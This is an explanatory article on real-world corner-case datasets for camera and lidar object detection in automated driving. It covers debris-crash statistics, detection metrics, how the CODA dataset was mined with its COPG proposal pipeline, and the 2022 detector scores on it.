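# Real-world corner-case datasets for camera and lidar object detection in driving

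## What a corner case is and how detection is scored

In automated driving, a corner case is an unusual object or situation that a vehicle's perception software is likely to miss or misread, such as a tyre lying in the lane or a chair that has fallen off a trailer. Corner-case datasets collect camera images and lidar scans of such cases, mostly from recorded driving on real roads, so that researchers can test whether a detector finds objects it was not trained to find.

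Objects in the road already cause crashes among ordinary drivers. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) estimates that the US had about 53,000 police-reported debris crashes a year from 2018 through 2023, with 5,467 injuries and 72 deaths a year. The 95% interval for yearly deaths runs from 55 to 89. National crash databases do not specifically record debris, so the researchers read 901 Michigan police reports, worked out what share of suspected debris crashes actually involved debris, and applied those shares to national counts. Vehicle parts, overwhelmingly tyres, were involved in about 29% of the Michigan debris crashes, and lost cargo such as sofas, mattresses and chairs in about 19%. In another 21%, the police could not identify the object.

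Some dataset papers cite an older, higher figure, such as the 125 deaths a year for 2011 to 2014 in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025). The drop to 72 doesn't show that roads became safer, because the foundation changed its method in between and warns against comparing the two estimates. In the new estimate, 49% of the deaths came in crashes where a driver first avoided the object and then hit something else. Swerving for a harmless plastic bag could cause the same kind of crash, so a detector's false alarms matter as well as its misses.

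Automated vehicles also hit debris. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, quotes a report of a crash with a Level 4 system engaged, meaning one that drives without human supervision within set limits. The vehicle struck a piece of debris in its lane, and the debris lodged in a front wheel well and caught fire as the vehicle drove on. Espeland works at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which requires companies to report such crashes. In NHTSA's data from July 2021 through June 2025, downed debris accounts for 17% of the 106 forward impacts by light vehicles with no safety driver, and for 33% of the 21 where a safety driver was aboard and the system was driving. NHTSA presents these figures only as description, and it is unclear from the quoted report whether the software missed the debris or detected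 it and judged it harmless.

A vehicle can hit an object because its software detected the object poorly or because it responded poorly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and follows 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which caused an injury. Waymo attributes the collisions to either the way the software detected the object or the way it responded. Its earlier *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) describes a vehicle that hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. One of the conditions for that kind of collision was a low "damage score" from the perception system. A vehicle can therefore hit an object that its software has detected, and a detection benchmark tests only whether the software detects the object.

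### What a detector takes in and puts out

A camera detector takes an image and returns a list of 2D boxes. Each box has a position and size, a class label such as "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1.

A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Each reflection becomes a point with three coordinates, and one sweep of the surroundings produces a point cloud. A lidar detector takes in the cloud and returns 3D boxes, each with a centre, length, width, height and heading. Lidar measures distance directly and works in the dark, but small or distant objects return few points. Unexpected objects in the recordings of Nekrasov and colleagues have fewer than 50 points on average.

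Most detectors used on driving data are closed-set, meaning they find a fixed list of classes and treat everything else as background. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced one of the main corner-case datasets, distinguishes two designs. A two-stage detector first proposes regions that might hold an object and then classifies each region, while a one-stage detector predicts classes and boxes directly at every position in the image. Both are trained in much the same way. Annotators draw boxes around every object on the class list, and training compares the detector's candidate regions with those boxes. A candidate that overlaps a labelled car well becomes an example of "car", while one that overlaps no labelled box becomes an example of background, and training lowers every object score the detector gives it.

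Suppose a training image contains a tyre. "Tyre" is not on the class list, so nobody drew a box around it, and the candidate boxes that cover it become background examples, like those that cover the asphalt. The detector may therefore learn to suppress tyres, which is worse than if the training images had contained none.

Datasets that label every pixel or point sometimes avoid this by putting odd items in a void class, which is labelled but left out of official training and scoring. Models are therefore not trained to treat void objects as background. However, Nekrasov and colleagues observe that current methods for finding unknown objects react strongly to things that were present but ignored in training.

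### Three ways to fail on a rare object

The detector may return **no box**. The planner (the software that chooses the vehicle's path) then treats the lane as free unless another sensor or program detects the object.

The detector may return a **box with a wrong known label**, for instance a chair labelled "pedestrian". The vehicle will probably still brake, but it may also wait for the chair to move as a pedestrian would. A simple confidence threshold often misses such mistakes because their confidence isn't low. The lidar models that Nekrasov and colleagues tested tended to assign unexpected objects to known classes with high confidence.

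The detector may also return a **poor box**. For example, the box may cover the cab of an overturned truck but not the trailer, so a path planned around the box would hit the trailer.

Whether a benchmark gives credit for a box with the wrong label depends on its matching rule. If the class must be right, a chair labelled "pedestrian" scores no better than a chair with no box. Class-agnostic matching counts an object as found if a box covers it, whatever the label. The choice of rule matters most for novel classes, which ordinary driving datasets don't label. A closed-set detector has no correct label for a dog, so the best it can do is box the dog with a wrong one, but it does have a correct label for an overturned truck, which belongs to a common class.

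### Three tasks that go beyond the fixed list

In *open-set detection*, the detector still draws boxes and labels known classes, but it marks objects of no known class as "unknown". Much of the literature says "open-world" instead, though the meaning of that term varies. Li and colleagues use it for detectors that explicitly mark unseen classes as unknown, whereas Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan (2025), in *Towards Open World Detection*, use it as an umbrella term for nearly every method that finds objects regardless of class.

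In *open-vocabulary detection*, the user supplies class names as text along with the image, and the detector looks for those classes. It can find a sofa without any boxed sofas in its training data, but only if the user types "sofa" or something close to it. This is a limitation for road debris, which police often cannot name.

*Anomaly segmentation* marks unknown objects with a mask instead of boxes. The model scores every pixel or lidar point for how likely it is to belong to an unknown object, and a threshold turns the scores into the mask. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) separates this known-or-unknown decision from two harder variants: telling individual unknown objects apart, and open-set panoptic segmentation, which segments known and unknown objects together.

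The tasks also place different demands on test data. For anomaly segmentation, Nekrasov and colleagues require that the test objects never appear in the training data, even unlabeled. They criticize CODA because its traffic cones and barriers may well appear in the training images, but they accept the same overlap for an open-set test. A dataset can therefore suit one task but not another, and its own description may not make clear which. Lost and Found, an early collection of small obstacles on the road, is presented as a detection dataset, but Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* that its labels are pixel masks and that nine previously unseen objects in its test set make it suitable for anomaly segmentation.

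### Levels of corner case

*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte and colleagues, 2019) gave an early definition, under which a corner case involves a "non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". That covers the tyre but barely addresses fog or a broken camera. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) adopts the definition and sorts camera corner cases into five levels by how hard they should in theory be to detect. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker and colleagues, 2021) extends the scheme to lidar and radar and groups the levels into layers. The lidar examples below come from its chart, which *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) reproduces.

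| Level | Layer | Camera example | Lidar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel (hardware and physical levels in the extended scheme) | Sensor | Dead pixels, overexposure at a tunnel exit | Broken mirror, black cars missing from the scan |
| Domain | Content | Snow, or traffic that keeps to the left | Unfamiliar shape of road markings |
| Object | Content | A bear in a residential street | A dust cloud |
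| Scene | Content | A fallen tree on the street, a demonstration | A sweeper cleaning the sidewalk |
| Scenario | Temporal | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer | The same kind of event across several scans |

Heidecker and colleagues also add a method layer, for corner cases that stem from uncertainty in the model or its data.

From here on, the focus is mainly on the object level, because CODA and its successors collect and label individual objects. The border between the object and scene levels is not firm. Breitenstein and colleagues classify traffic cones around an old oil spill as a scene-level case, because the cones are known objects in an unusual place. In CODA, cones are a novel class and make up a good part of the object-level cases. Both choices make sense, because whether a cone is "known" depends on the class list used.

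Schmidt and colleagues build their criticism of such schemes on this dependence. Lists of examples, they argue, reflect what people find difficult and ignore what a model has trained on. One such scheme classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler sell automated systems that operate only in traffic jams. Their own definition refers to the training data alone. A new input $\tilde{x}$ with label $\tilde{y}$ is a corner case if and only if

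$$P_D(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) \approx 0,$$

where $P_D$ is the distribution of the labelled training data. The case is *semantic* if the label is new and a patch of the image looks unfamiliar while the image as a whole looks ordinary, as with a chair on a normal street. It is *covariate* if the labels are familiar and the whole image has shifted, as in fog. It follows that adding foggy images to the training set stops fog from being a corner case.

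This definition is cleaner, but dataset builders can hardly apply it, because nobody outside a company knows its training data and the formula has no cutoff for "close to zero". Builders use fixed rules instead. Under CODA's rules, for example, a corner case is roughly an object that could get in the vehicle's way and is either outside the common classes or an odd specimen of one.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *ExceptionDrive* that an object's type isn't enough to judge the danger, because the right response to the same vehicle may be to stop, yield or drive around it, depending on where it stands. They edited hazards into real driving scenes and ran seven planners on them. The planned paths entered the hazard region in 78% to 92% of the scenes. Because the hazards were edited in, the exact rates may not carry over to the road, but the argument about location doesn't depend on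 them.

### How the scores work

Scoring a box starts with intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and the true region divided by their combined extent:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no overlap, and it uses areas for 2D boxes and volumes for 3D ones. The same position error lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. Shifting a correctly sized box by 20 centimetres along the width of a 60-centimetre tyre reduces the IoU from 1 to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The same shift along the length of a 4.5-metre car reduces it to 4.3/4.7, or about 0.91.

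A benchmark then sets an IoU threshold, often 0.5, and counts an object as found if some box reaches it. *Recall* is the share of labelled objects found. *Precision* is the share of predicted boxes that match an object. Take an invented image with four labelled objects (two cars, a chair and a tyre) for which a detector returns five boxes:

| Confidence | Predicted label | What the box covers | IoU |
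|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Car | First car | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | Car | Second car | 0.82 |
| 0.70 | Pedestrian | A shadow | 0 |
| 0.60 | Pedestrian | The chair | 0.62 |
| 0.40 | Car | A reflection | 0 |

With class-agnostic matching at a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds three of the four objects, so recall is 75%. Three of its five boxes match an object, so precision is 60%. If the label must also be right, the chair no longer counts as a match, and recall falls to 50% and precision to 40%.

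*Average recall* (AR) is the mean recall across several IoU thresholds, commonly the ten from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The first car is detected at nine of the ten thresholds, the second car at seven, the chair at three and the tyre at none, so AR is 19 out of 40, or 47.5%. For the chair and the tyre alone, it is 3 out of 20, or 15%. A low AR on rare objects can come from missing boxes or from loose ones, and AR alone is not enough to tell which.

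*Average precision* (AP) also takes false detections into account. To compute it, one goes down the list of boxes from most to least confident, records the precision each time a new object is found, and averages these values over all labelled objects, with zero for any never found. At a threshold of 0.5 and ignoring class labels, the cars give 1/1 and 2/2, the chair gives 3/4 because the false detection of the shadow has higher confidence, and the tyre gives 0. The AP is therefore 69%. Without the shadow box it would be 75%, but the AR would not change. Real benchmarks pool all test images and usually compute the scores separately for each class. The means over classes are called mAP and mAR.

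Li and colleagues chose average recall (AR) as the main metric for CODA. Recall works better than precision when annotators have labelled only the rare objects in a scene, because a correct box on an unlabelled car would count as a false detection and lower precision. However, AR barely penalises a detector for predicting boxes all over an image. Benchmarks limit this by capping the number of boxes per image.

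Two further metrics measure how well a score separates unknown items from known ones, where an item may be a box, a pixel or a lidar point. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown item gets a higher "unknown" score than a randomly chosen known item. Guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of known items wrongly flagged as unknown when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown items, so lower is better. Papers on image classifiers often reverse the roles, setting the threshold to accept 95% of the known items and reporting the share of unknown items accepted as known.

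AUROC and FPR95 can both make a method look better than it is when unknown items are very rare. If 50 of the 100,000 points in a scan belong to a tyre, a seemingly good FPR95 of 5% means that the method flags about 5,000 other points along with about 48 tyre points, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged points lies on the tyre. AP computed over points reveals this problem because it is based on precision. When AUROC and FPR95 are computed over boxes, they also leave out objects that the detector missed altogether, because an object without a box gets no score. This is one reason why detection needs its own definition of out-of-distribution.

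## How CODA was mined from driving logs

Li and colleagues built CODA by searching three existing driving datasets: KITTI, from a mid-sized German city; nuScenes, whose scenes they place in Singapore; and ONCE, a far larger collection from several Chinese cities. They found 1,500 scenes, each a single camera image, with 5,937 corner cases in 34 classes.

### Risk and novelty

An object has to meet two criteria to count as a corner case. *Risk* means the object blocks, or is about to block, a path the vehicle could take, which rules out trees and buildings beside the road. *Novelty* means it belongs to none of the common classes or is an unusual specimen of one, such as an overturned truck. Li and colleagues used as common classes the six that Han, Liang and colleagues (2021) labelled in *SODA10M*, a dataset of Chinese street images: pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle.

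That list is short, so buses and motorcycles count as novel. However, a detector trained on SODA10M may have already learned to find buses under the label "tram". Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2022), who won a competition on an extended version of CODA, report in *1st Place Solution for SSLAD Challenge 2022* that "tram" in SODA10M is the same class as "bus" in CODA.

Over 90% of CODA's objects belong to novel classes, so overturned trucks and other odd specimens of common classes make up less than a tenth. The three sources contribute very different objects:

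| Source | Scenes | Corner cases | Classes | Four most frequent classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONCE | 1,057 | 4,413 | 32 | Traffic cone, bollard, barrier, traffic sign |
| KITTI | 309 | 399 | 6 | Trailer, recreational vehicle, motorcycle, bus |
| nuScenes | 134 | 1,125 | 17 | Traffic cone, barrier, traffic sign, dustbin |
| Total | 1,500 | 5,937 | 34 | |

Cones, barriers and similar traffic equipment make up the majority of the corner cases, while some classes have only a handful of examples. Of the objects in the four most frequent classes of the ONCE part, Li and colleagues count 45% as cones, 31% as bollards and 16% as barriers. They argue that this mix reflects real roads, where such objects are more common and often stand in large groups. That's fair, but recall pooled over all of CODA's objects then mostly measures whether a detector finds roadworks equipment. A detector that learned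 only cones would raise its pooled recall a lot while still missing every other kind of object, including dogs.

### From a point cloud to a list of candidates

ONCE supplies most of CODA and is the hardest of the three to search. Mao, Niu and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *One Million Scenes for Autonomous Driving*. They recorded 144 hours of driving with a 40-beam lidar and seven cameras and kept two frames per second, about a million in all. They labelled only 16,000 of these, in five classes (car, bus, truck, pedestrian and cyclist), so the labels don't help find other objects, such as dogs. By their estimate, a skilled worker can annotate 100 to 200 frames a day. At that rate, labelling everything would take one person at least 5,000 working days. Looking only for rare objects would be quicker, but still a huge job.

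Li and colleagues wrote a program called COPG (corner-case proposal generation) to propose candidate corner cases. It takes a lidar point cloud and a camera image and returns boxes around the candidates in the image. The data it searches doesn't need labels, though two of its components are models trained on other labelled data.

To see how it works, imagine a dog about 60 centimetres tall, standing side-on in the lane 15 metres ahead.

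COPG starts by removing the ground. It uses RANSAC, a standard method that fits a plane to a few randomly chosen points, counts how many other points lie close to that plane, and repeats this many times. COPG treats the plane with the most nearby points as the road. Without this step, the road's points would connect a dog standing on it to everything else. Li and colleagues also wanted to remove tin cans and small branches.

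The paper doesn't give the height below which points count as ground. If it were 20 centimetres, ground removal would delete the points on the dog's lower legs and keep the rest. A car tyre lying flat is only about 20 centimetres high, so almost all of its points would be deleted, as would those on a plank or an exhaust pipe. This matters because tyres and other vehicle parts are often involved in debris crashes.

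COPG then groups the remaining points into objects. The method comes from Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss (2016), who describe it in *Fast Range Image-Based Segmentation of Sparse 3D Laser Scans for Online Operation*. It works on a range image, a grid with one row per laser beam and one column per direction, in which each pixel holds a measured distance. Take two neighbouring pixels with distances $d_1$ (the longer) and $d_2$, and let $\alpha$ be the known angle between the two laser pulses. Draw a line between the two points they hit. The angle between this line and the longer pulse, measured at the farther point, is

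$$\beta = \arctan\frac{d_2 \sin\alpha}{d_1 - d_2\cos\alpha}.$$

If $\beta$ is large, the line runs across the view, as the surface of a single object usually does, whereas a small $\beta$ means the distance jumps from one pixel to the next, which suggests two objects. COPG puts both points in the same object if $\beta$ is above 8°. It starts from one pixel, tests the four pixels next to it, then the neighbours of those that pass, and continues until no new pixels pass.

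Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2°. Two neighbouring points on the dog's flank, at 15.00 and 15.05 metres, give a $\beta$ of about 46°, so the program keeps them together. A point on the dog and one on a parked car 10 metres behind it give a $\beta$ of 0.3°, so the program separates them. At 15 metres, the program separates neighbouring points if their distances differ by more than about 37 centimetres. This tolerance grows in proportion to distance, which suits lidar because its points also spread out with distance.

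The method is attractive partly because it is fast. Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss processed each scan in about 4 milliseconds, while a conventional method that clustered points in 3D space took 4 seconds. At those speeds, one processor core would process a million scans in about an hour with their method and in 46 days with the conventional one.

Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss point out that the rule can split a wall into pieces where the wall runs nearly parallel to the laser beam, and a long barrier seen from its end could be split in the same way. The rule can also merge objects that stand close together at the same distance. If the dog is pressed against its owner's leg, the readings pass smoothly from dog to person and COPG may well treat them as one object.

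Next, COPG projects each cluster into the camera image and draws a 2D box around it. It discards clusters with very few points and those whose nearest point is more than 50 metres away. A car at 120 km/h covers 50 metres in a second and a half, so the search concentrates on objects that a fast vehicle should already have detected. Li and colleagues tried doubling the limit to 100 metres, which added only 26 proposals and found no more of the labelled objects. But they tested this only on the 1,057 scenes they had already chosen with the pipeline's help, so the test doesn't measure what a longer range would have found in the rest of ONCE.

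### Two filters that remove most of the candidates

At this point the list contains the dog, but also every nearby tree, house, parked car and pedestrian. COPG removes the trees and houses using DeepLabv3+, a model trained on Cityscapes street images to assign each pixel to a class. Nine classes count as background: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, vegetation, terrain and sky. If background covers more than 45% of a box, COPG drops the box.

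The standard Cityscapes class list has no dog and no "none of these" option, so the model has to give the dog a wrong label, and whether the dog is kept depends on which one. If the model labels most of the dog's pixels as road or vegetation, the dog is dropped. If it labels them as a person, the dog is probably kept, though not by a wide margin, because the asphalt visible between its legs and in the corners of the box also counts as background. Thin and irregular objects fill less of their boxes than compact ones, so they are more likely to be dropped. So are objects that resemble a background class, such as a bollard that the model labels as a pole or a concrete barrier that it labels as a wall.

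The results depend heavily on the 45% limit. When Li and colleagues lowered it to 30% on the chosen ONCE scenes, the number of proposals fell from 1,522 to 834 and average recall fell from 5.1% to 2.6%. Raising it to 75% increased the number of proposals to 2,315 but average recall only to 6.1%.

The last filter is meant to keep only novel objects. Li and colleagues ran a Cascade R-CNN detector for common classes, trained on millions of scenes from a private dataset similar to ONCE. COPG deletes every candidate whose IoU with one of this detector's boxes exceeds 0.25. This removes parked cars and pedestrians but keeps an overturned truck if the detector misses it. Li and colleagues preferred a detector to human labels for this step because human labels would have removed the overturned truck along with ordinary trucks.

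COPG keeps the dog only if the detector draws no box over it. If the detector boxes the dog as a pedestrian, COPG treats it as a common object and deletes it. COPG also deletes the dog if it is merged into a cluster with its owner and the cluster's box overlaps enough with the owner's box. The dog therefore reaches a human annotator only if another model misclassifies it as something like a person and the detector does not.

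This filter also affects what a benchmark built from its output can measure. It keeps rare objects that the detector missed entirely and removes those it boxed but gave a wrong known label, along with many it boxed poorly, since an IoU of 0.25 is a low threshold. The pipeline therefore tends to discard objects that an ordinary detector would have found under class-agnostic matching, which explains part of any low recall on the ONCE scenes. Detectors do score lower on these scenes than on CODA as a whole, and Li and colleagues correctly conclude that the ONCE part is harder. But its objects also differ from those in the other two parts, so the filter may not be the whole explanation. Nobody outside the project can measure the filter's share exactly, because the training data of the filtering detector are private.

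### What the annotators added

COPG flagged about 10% of ONCE, or roughly 100,000 scenes. Annotators examined these and discarded every scene without a valid corner case, which left 1,057, about 1% of those flagged. The filtering still saved them from having to check the other 900,000 or so scenes.

In the remaining scenes, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, suggested a class for each object. Annotators corrected the classes and added corner cases that COPG had missed. They also redrew the boxes, because the projection from lidar to camera is often inaccurate. Two other annotators checked each annotator's work. Objects that nobody could identify or categorise went into a class called "misc". In the example, an annotator would confirm that the dog is in the vehicle's way, accept or correct the label "dog", and extend the box down to the dog's paws.

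With its final settings, COPG makes 1,522 proposals on the ONCE scenes, while the finished labels contain 4,413 objects. Even if every proposal had been correct, people would have had to supply about two thirds of the boxes, either by adding objects or by splitting a cluster that covered several cones.

This reduces the selection effects, but unevenly. A tyre lying flat on the road that COPG deleted along with the ground can still enter the dataset if a nearby cone got the scene flagged, because an annotator then looks at the image and sees the tyre. The same tyre alone on an empty road would be missed. CODA's ONCE part therefore probably contains too many objects from cluttered places such as roadworks, and too few that lie alone in ordinary lanes. OpenAD, a later dataset, starts its search from the camera images, so it doesn't depend on lidar clusters in this way.

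The 1,057 scenes are about 0.1% of ONCE. That is the yield of this particular search, and it is weak evidence for Li and colleagues' view that corner cases are rare in real driving. At two scenes per second, 1,057 scenes correspond to less than nine minutes out of 144 hours. Cones, bollards and barriers very likely got in the way for longer than that in Chinese cities. Either the filters lost many of these scenes or the annotators applied the criteria strictly, perhaps skipping near-identical frames.

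Night driving also seems to be underrepresented, at only 9% of CODA's scenes. Even if all of those came from ONCE, night would make up about 13% of CODA's ONCE scenes, whereas Mao and colleagues' breakdown puts 20% of ONCE at night. (A sentence in their paper swaps the figures for night and rain, but the itemised shares add up to 100% only with night at 20%.) The reason for the shortfall is unclear. Lidar works equally well in the dark, but the two filtering models and the annotators all relied on camera images.

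Li and colleagues did not use COPG on KITTI and nuScenes because these datasets are small. Instead, they selected objects by hand from those the datasets already labeled as uncommon. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, gives KITTI's "misc" category as an example of such labels. The selection effect is different in these parts of CODA because they could include only objects that the original annotators had labeled. The objects from KITTI are mostly trailers and recreational vehicles, which are unusual but large and easy to see.

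### Testing the pipeline as a detector

Because the KITTI part was built without COPG, it allows a fair check of how much the pipeline finds. Li and colleagues treated COPG's proposals as a detector's output and compared them with Faster R-CNN, a widely used two-stage detector, and with two anomaly detection methods they had adapted to return boxes. The scores are recall in percent, at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3. "Medium" objects cover between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels, and "large" ones cover more.

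| Method | Medium, IoU 0.5 | Medium, IoU 0.3 | Large, IoU 0.5 | Large, IoU 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPG | 23.8 | 39.6 | 44.9 | 63.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.7 | 26.4 | 8.3 | 28.8 |
| Synthesize then Compare | 9.0 | 12.3 | 17.7 | 33.3 |
| Memory-based OOD detection | 2.2 | 6.6 | 21.8 | 39.5 |

COPG scores highest in every column. At the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, it finds more than five times as many large objects as Faster R-CNN, but at 0.3 it finds only about twice as many. Faster R-CNN therefore misses many of these objects at 0.5 because its boxes fit badly, rather than because it returns no box. COPG also has the advantage of using lidar as well as the camera, while the other methods use only the image.

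COPG's misses matter more than its lead for judging CODA. Even with the lenient threshold, it missed about a third of the large objects and 60% of the medium ones. These objects were mostly trailers, recreational vehicles, motorcycles and buses, which rise well above the ground. KITTI's part contains no small corner cases, so the test doesn't show how well COPG finds a tyre or a distant dog. A missed object doesn't always mean a missed scene, because one remaining proposal is enough to bring the scene to an annotator. But COPG has only one chance per frame to detect an object that appears alone, and nobody has inspected the 90% of ONCE that it filtered out.

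### The 2022 extension

While their paper was under review, Li and colleagues added 8,711 scenes with more than 28,000 new corner cases. The enlarged dataset, CODA2022, combines these scenes with the 1,057 ONCE images from the original set, for a total of 9,768 images, but leaves out the original KITTI and nuScenes images. According to CODA's documentation, CODA2022 contains 80,180 labelled objects in 43 categories.

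In an important change from the original labelling, annotators boxed every object in seven common categories (the earlier six plus bus), whether or not it was a corner case, but in novel categories they boxed only objects that obstruct the road or might do so. A flag on each box records whether the object is a corner case. By the counts above, about two in five labelled objects are corner cases, and most of the rest are presumably ordinary traffic.

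The additional boxes make average precision usable for the common categories. It remains unreliable for novel categories because objects such as a dustbin on the pavement still have no label. Even so, SSLAD's *Challenges* page lists class-agnostic precision over all categories as one of the four metrics for the 2022 workshop competition, which used the dataset.

CODA2022 has a validation set and a test set of 4,884 images each. All 43 categories occur in the test set but only 29 in the validation set, to imitate a vehicle that meets new kinds of object after deployment. The 14 categories found only in the test set serve this purpose best, particularly since, as Zhao and colleagues report, the organisers let competitors use the validation data freely, including for training. The competition also allowed training on SODA10M and ONCE, the sources of the test images, so a model could have been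 trained on some test images without their labels. The CODA team released the test labels in February 2024, and since then the test set has protected against overfitting only as far as researchers choose not to train on it.

The CODA images that come from SODA10M can't have matching lidar data, although the project page advertises about 10,000 scenes with "well-aligned lidar data". Han and colleagues obtained those images by asking tens of thousands of taxi drivers to take a picture every ten seconds with phones or driving recorders, and no lidar was on board. COPG starts from a point cloud, so it can't have run on these images in its published form. CODA's documentation doesn't explain how the team searched them instead.

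The source datasets include point clouds for the ONCE, KITTI and nuScenes scenes. The CODA download includes the ONCE images, but for KITTI and nuScenes it has only the labels and an index of frames. For licensing reasons, users have to get the sensor data from the original datasets. All of CODA's boxes are two-dimensional and drawn in the camera image. To score a lidar detector on them, a researcher would have to project its 3D boxes into the image, and errors in that projection would lower the IoU. CODA's annotators had to redraw many of COPG's boxes by hand because of such errors.

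## What detectors and vision-language models score on CODA

Li and colleagues published the first scores on CODA in 2022. They tested six detector designs, trained only on ordinary driving data, on CODA's 1,500 images. The highest average recall (AR) was 12.8%. Since then, detectors trained on some of CODA's own labels have reached about 80%. Most of that rise probably comes from the labels rather than from better detector designs. The low scores in 2022 had several causes besides how unusual the objects were.

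### The 2022 experiment

Each detector had trained on one of three datasets: SODA10M, or the American collections BDD100K and Waymo Open Dataset. Li and colleagues report the results under four headings:

- **ORIGIN** is the score on held-out images from the dataset the detector trained on.
- **CORNER** covers all of CODA's labelled objects. Any box that fits an object counts, whatever its label.
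- **COMMON** covers only objects in SODA10M's six classes. The label has to be right, although all vehicles count as one class.
- **NOVEL** covers the remaining objects, pooled into a single class. Only boxes with a label outside the six common classes count.

CODA ignores the label under CORNER because it treats detecting an obstacle as more important than identifying it, which makes sense for emergency braking.

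An example shows why Li and colleagues use recall rather than average precision (AP). Suppose an image shows 20 objects, and annotators labelled the four corner cases but not the 16 ordinary cars and pedestrians. A perfect detector returns 20 boxes. It finds all four labelled objects, so its recall is 100%, but only four of its boxes match a label, so its precision is 20%. If it is more confident about every ordinary object than about any corner case, its AP is 13%. A second detector that returns a single box, on one of the corner cases, has a recall of only 25% but an AP of 25%. AP would therefore rank it above the perfect detector, while recall would rank it below.

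The table gives selected results, in percent. The two middle columns show CORNER recall at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and CORNER AR using only the ten most confident boxes per image.

| Detector | Trained on | ORIGIN | CORNER | CORNER, IoU 0.5 | CORNER, ten boxes | COMMON | NOVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 | 4.8 | 27.5 | 9.7 |
| Cascade R-CNN | BDD100K | 41.4 | 10.4 | 18.5 | 4.5 | 25.7 | 6.9 |
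| Sparse R-CNN | Waymo | 49.8 | 10.1 | 19.6 | 4.7 | 29.5 | 7.6 |
| RetinaNet | SODA10M | 50.7 | 11.9 | 25.2 | 5.4 | 28.7 | – |
| Cascade R-CNN | SODA10M | 51.6 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 5.5 | 27.2 | – |
| ORE | SODA10M | 59.7 | 8.3 | 16.4 | 5.6 | 18.5 | 3.4 |

RetinaNet trained on BDD100K has the highest CORNER score, 12.8%. This score is an average recall (AR) over strict and lenient IoU thresholds. At the most lenient threshold, RetinaNet detected 23% of the objects. Its AR was 21.0% for large objects and 4.1% for small ones (under 32 × 32 pixels).

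Li and colleagues describe the fall from ORIGIN to CORNER as "30%-50%". These figures are percentage points, and they understate the relative loss, which runs from 68% to 89% across the six designs and three training sets. Cascade R-CNN trained on SODA10M, for instance, fell from 51.6% to 8.3%, a loss of 43.3 points, or 84% of its original score.

### What the drop measures

Several factors besides unfamiliar objects could have contributed to the drop. The detectors faced new cameras and new cities, some of the objects were in CODA because another detector had missed them, and the matching rule changed between the two scores. The number of boxes a detector returns also affects the result.

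RetinaNet's lead over Cascade R-CNN may come largely from returning more boxes. When trained on SODA10M, RetinaNet returned an average of 86 boxes per image and Cascade R-CNN 21. With ten boxes each, RetinaNet's lead disappears (5.4% against 5.5%), as Li and colleagues point out. But the ten-box limit penalises a detector for being good at its usual job. In the image with 20 objects, a detector that is most confident about ordinary cars would use all ten boxes on unlabelled objects and score zero. Neither column therefore gives a reliable ranking.

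Returning more boxes doesn't always raise the score. Li and colleagues also tested region proposal networks, the part of a two-stage detector that proposes regions without classifying them. When trained on SODA10M, the one from Faster R-CNN returned 1,000 boxes per image but scored only 8.1%, against RetinaNet's 11.9%. They take this as a sign that training with class labels helps a detector recognise objects in general. The evidence is weaker if they kept the COCO evaluation protocol's standard limit, which counts only the 100 most confident boxes.

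**Familiar classes in a new setting.** The COMMON column covers only classes that the detectors had learned to find, yet recall still fell sharply. For Cascade R-CNN trained on SODA10M, it fell from 51.6% to 27.2%, which accounts for more than half of the 43-point drop. Across all the detectors, including ORE, recall on COMMON classes fell by an average of about 21 points.

New cities and cameras do not explain all of that. CODA includes objects from common classes only if they are unusual, so the COMMON group contains overturned trucks and oddly dressed cyclists rather than a representative sample of traffic. The group is also small, with fewer than a tenth of CODA's 5,937 objects. Recall for small COMMON objects is always a multiple of 10%, such as 0%, 40% or 70%, as one would expect if there were a single such object scored at ten IoU thresholds.

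Some indirect evidence suggests that the country matters less than the objects. SODA10M and the ONCE part of CODA show Chinese streets, while BDD100K shows American ones. Yet RetinaNet scored almost the same on the common objects in the ONCE part after training on SODA10M (29.8%) as after training on BDD100K (30.1%). However, BDD100K has many more labelled training images, which may have made up for the difference in scenery.

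COPG's filter, which removed candidates that a detector had already boxed, was used only on the ONCE part. Scores are lower there, as expected if the filter made the benchmark harder. RetinaNet trained on BDD100K scores 10.2% on the ONCE part and 12.8% overall. Since CORNER recall pools all objects, these figures imply a score of about 20% on the KITTI and nuScenes parts together. Cascade R-CNN trained on SODA10M scores 5.6% on ONCE and, by the same calculation, about 16% on the rest.

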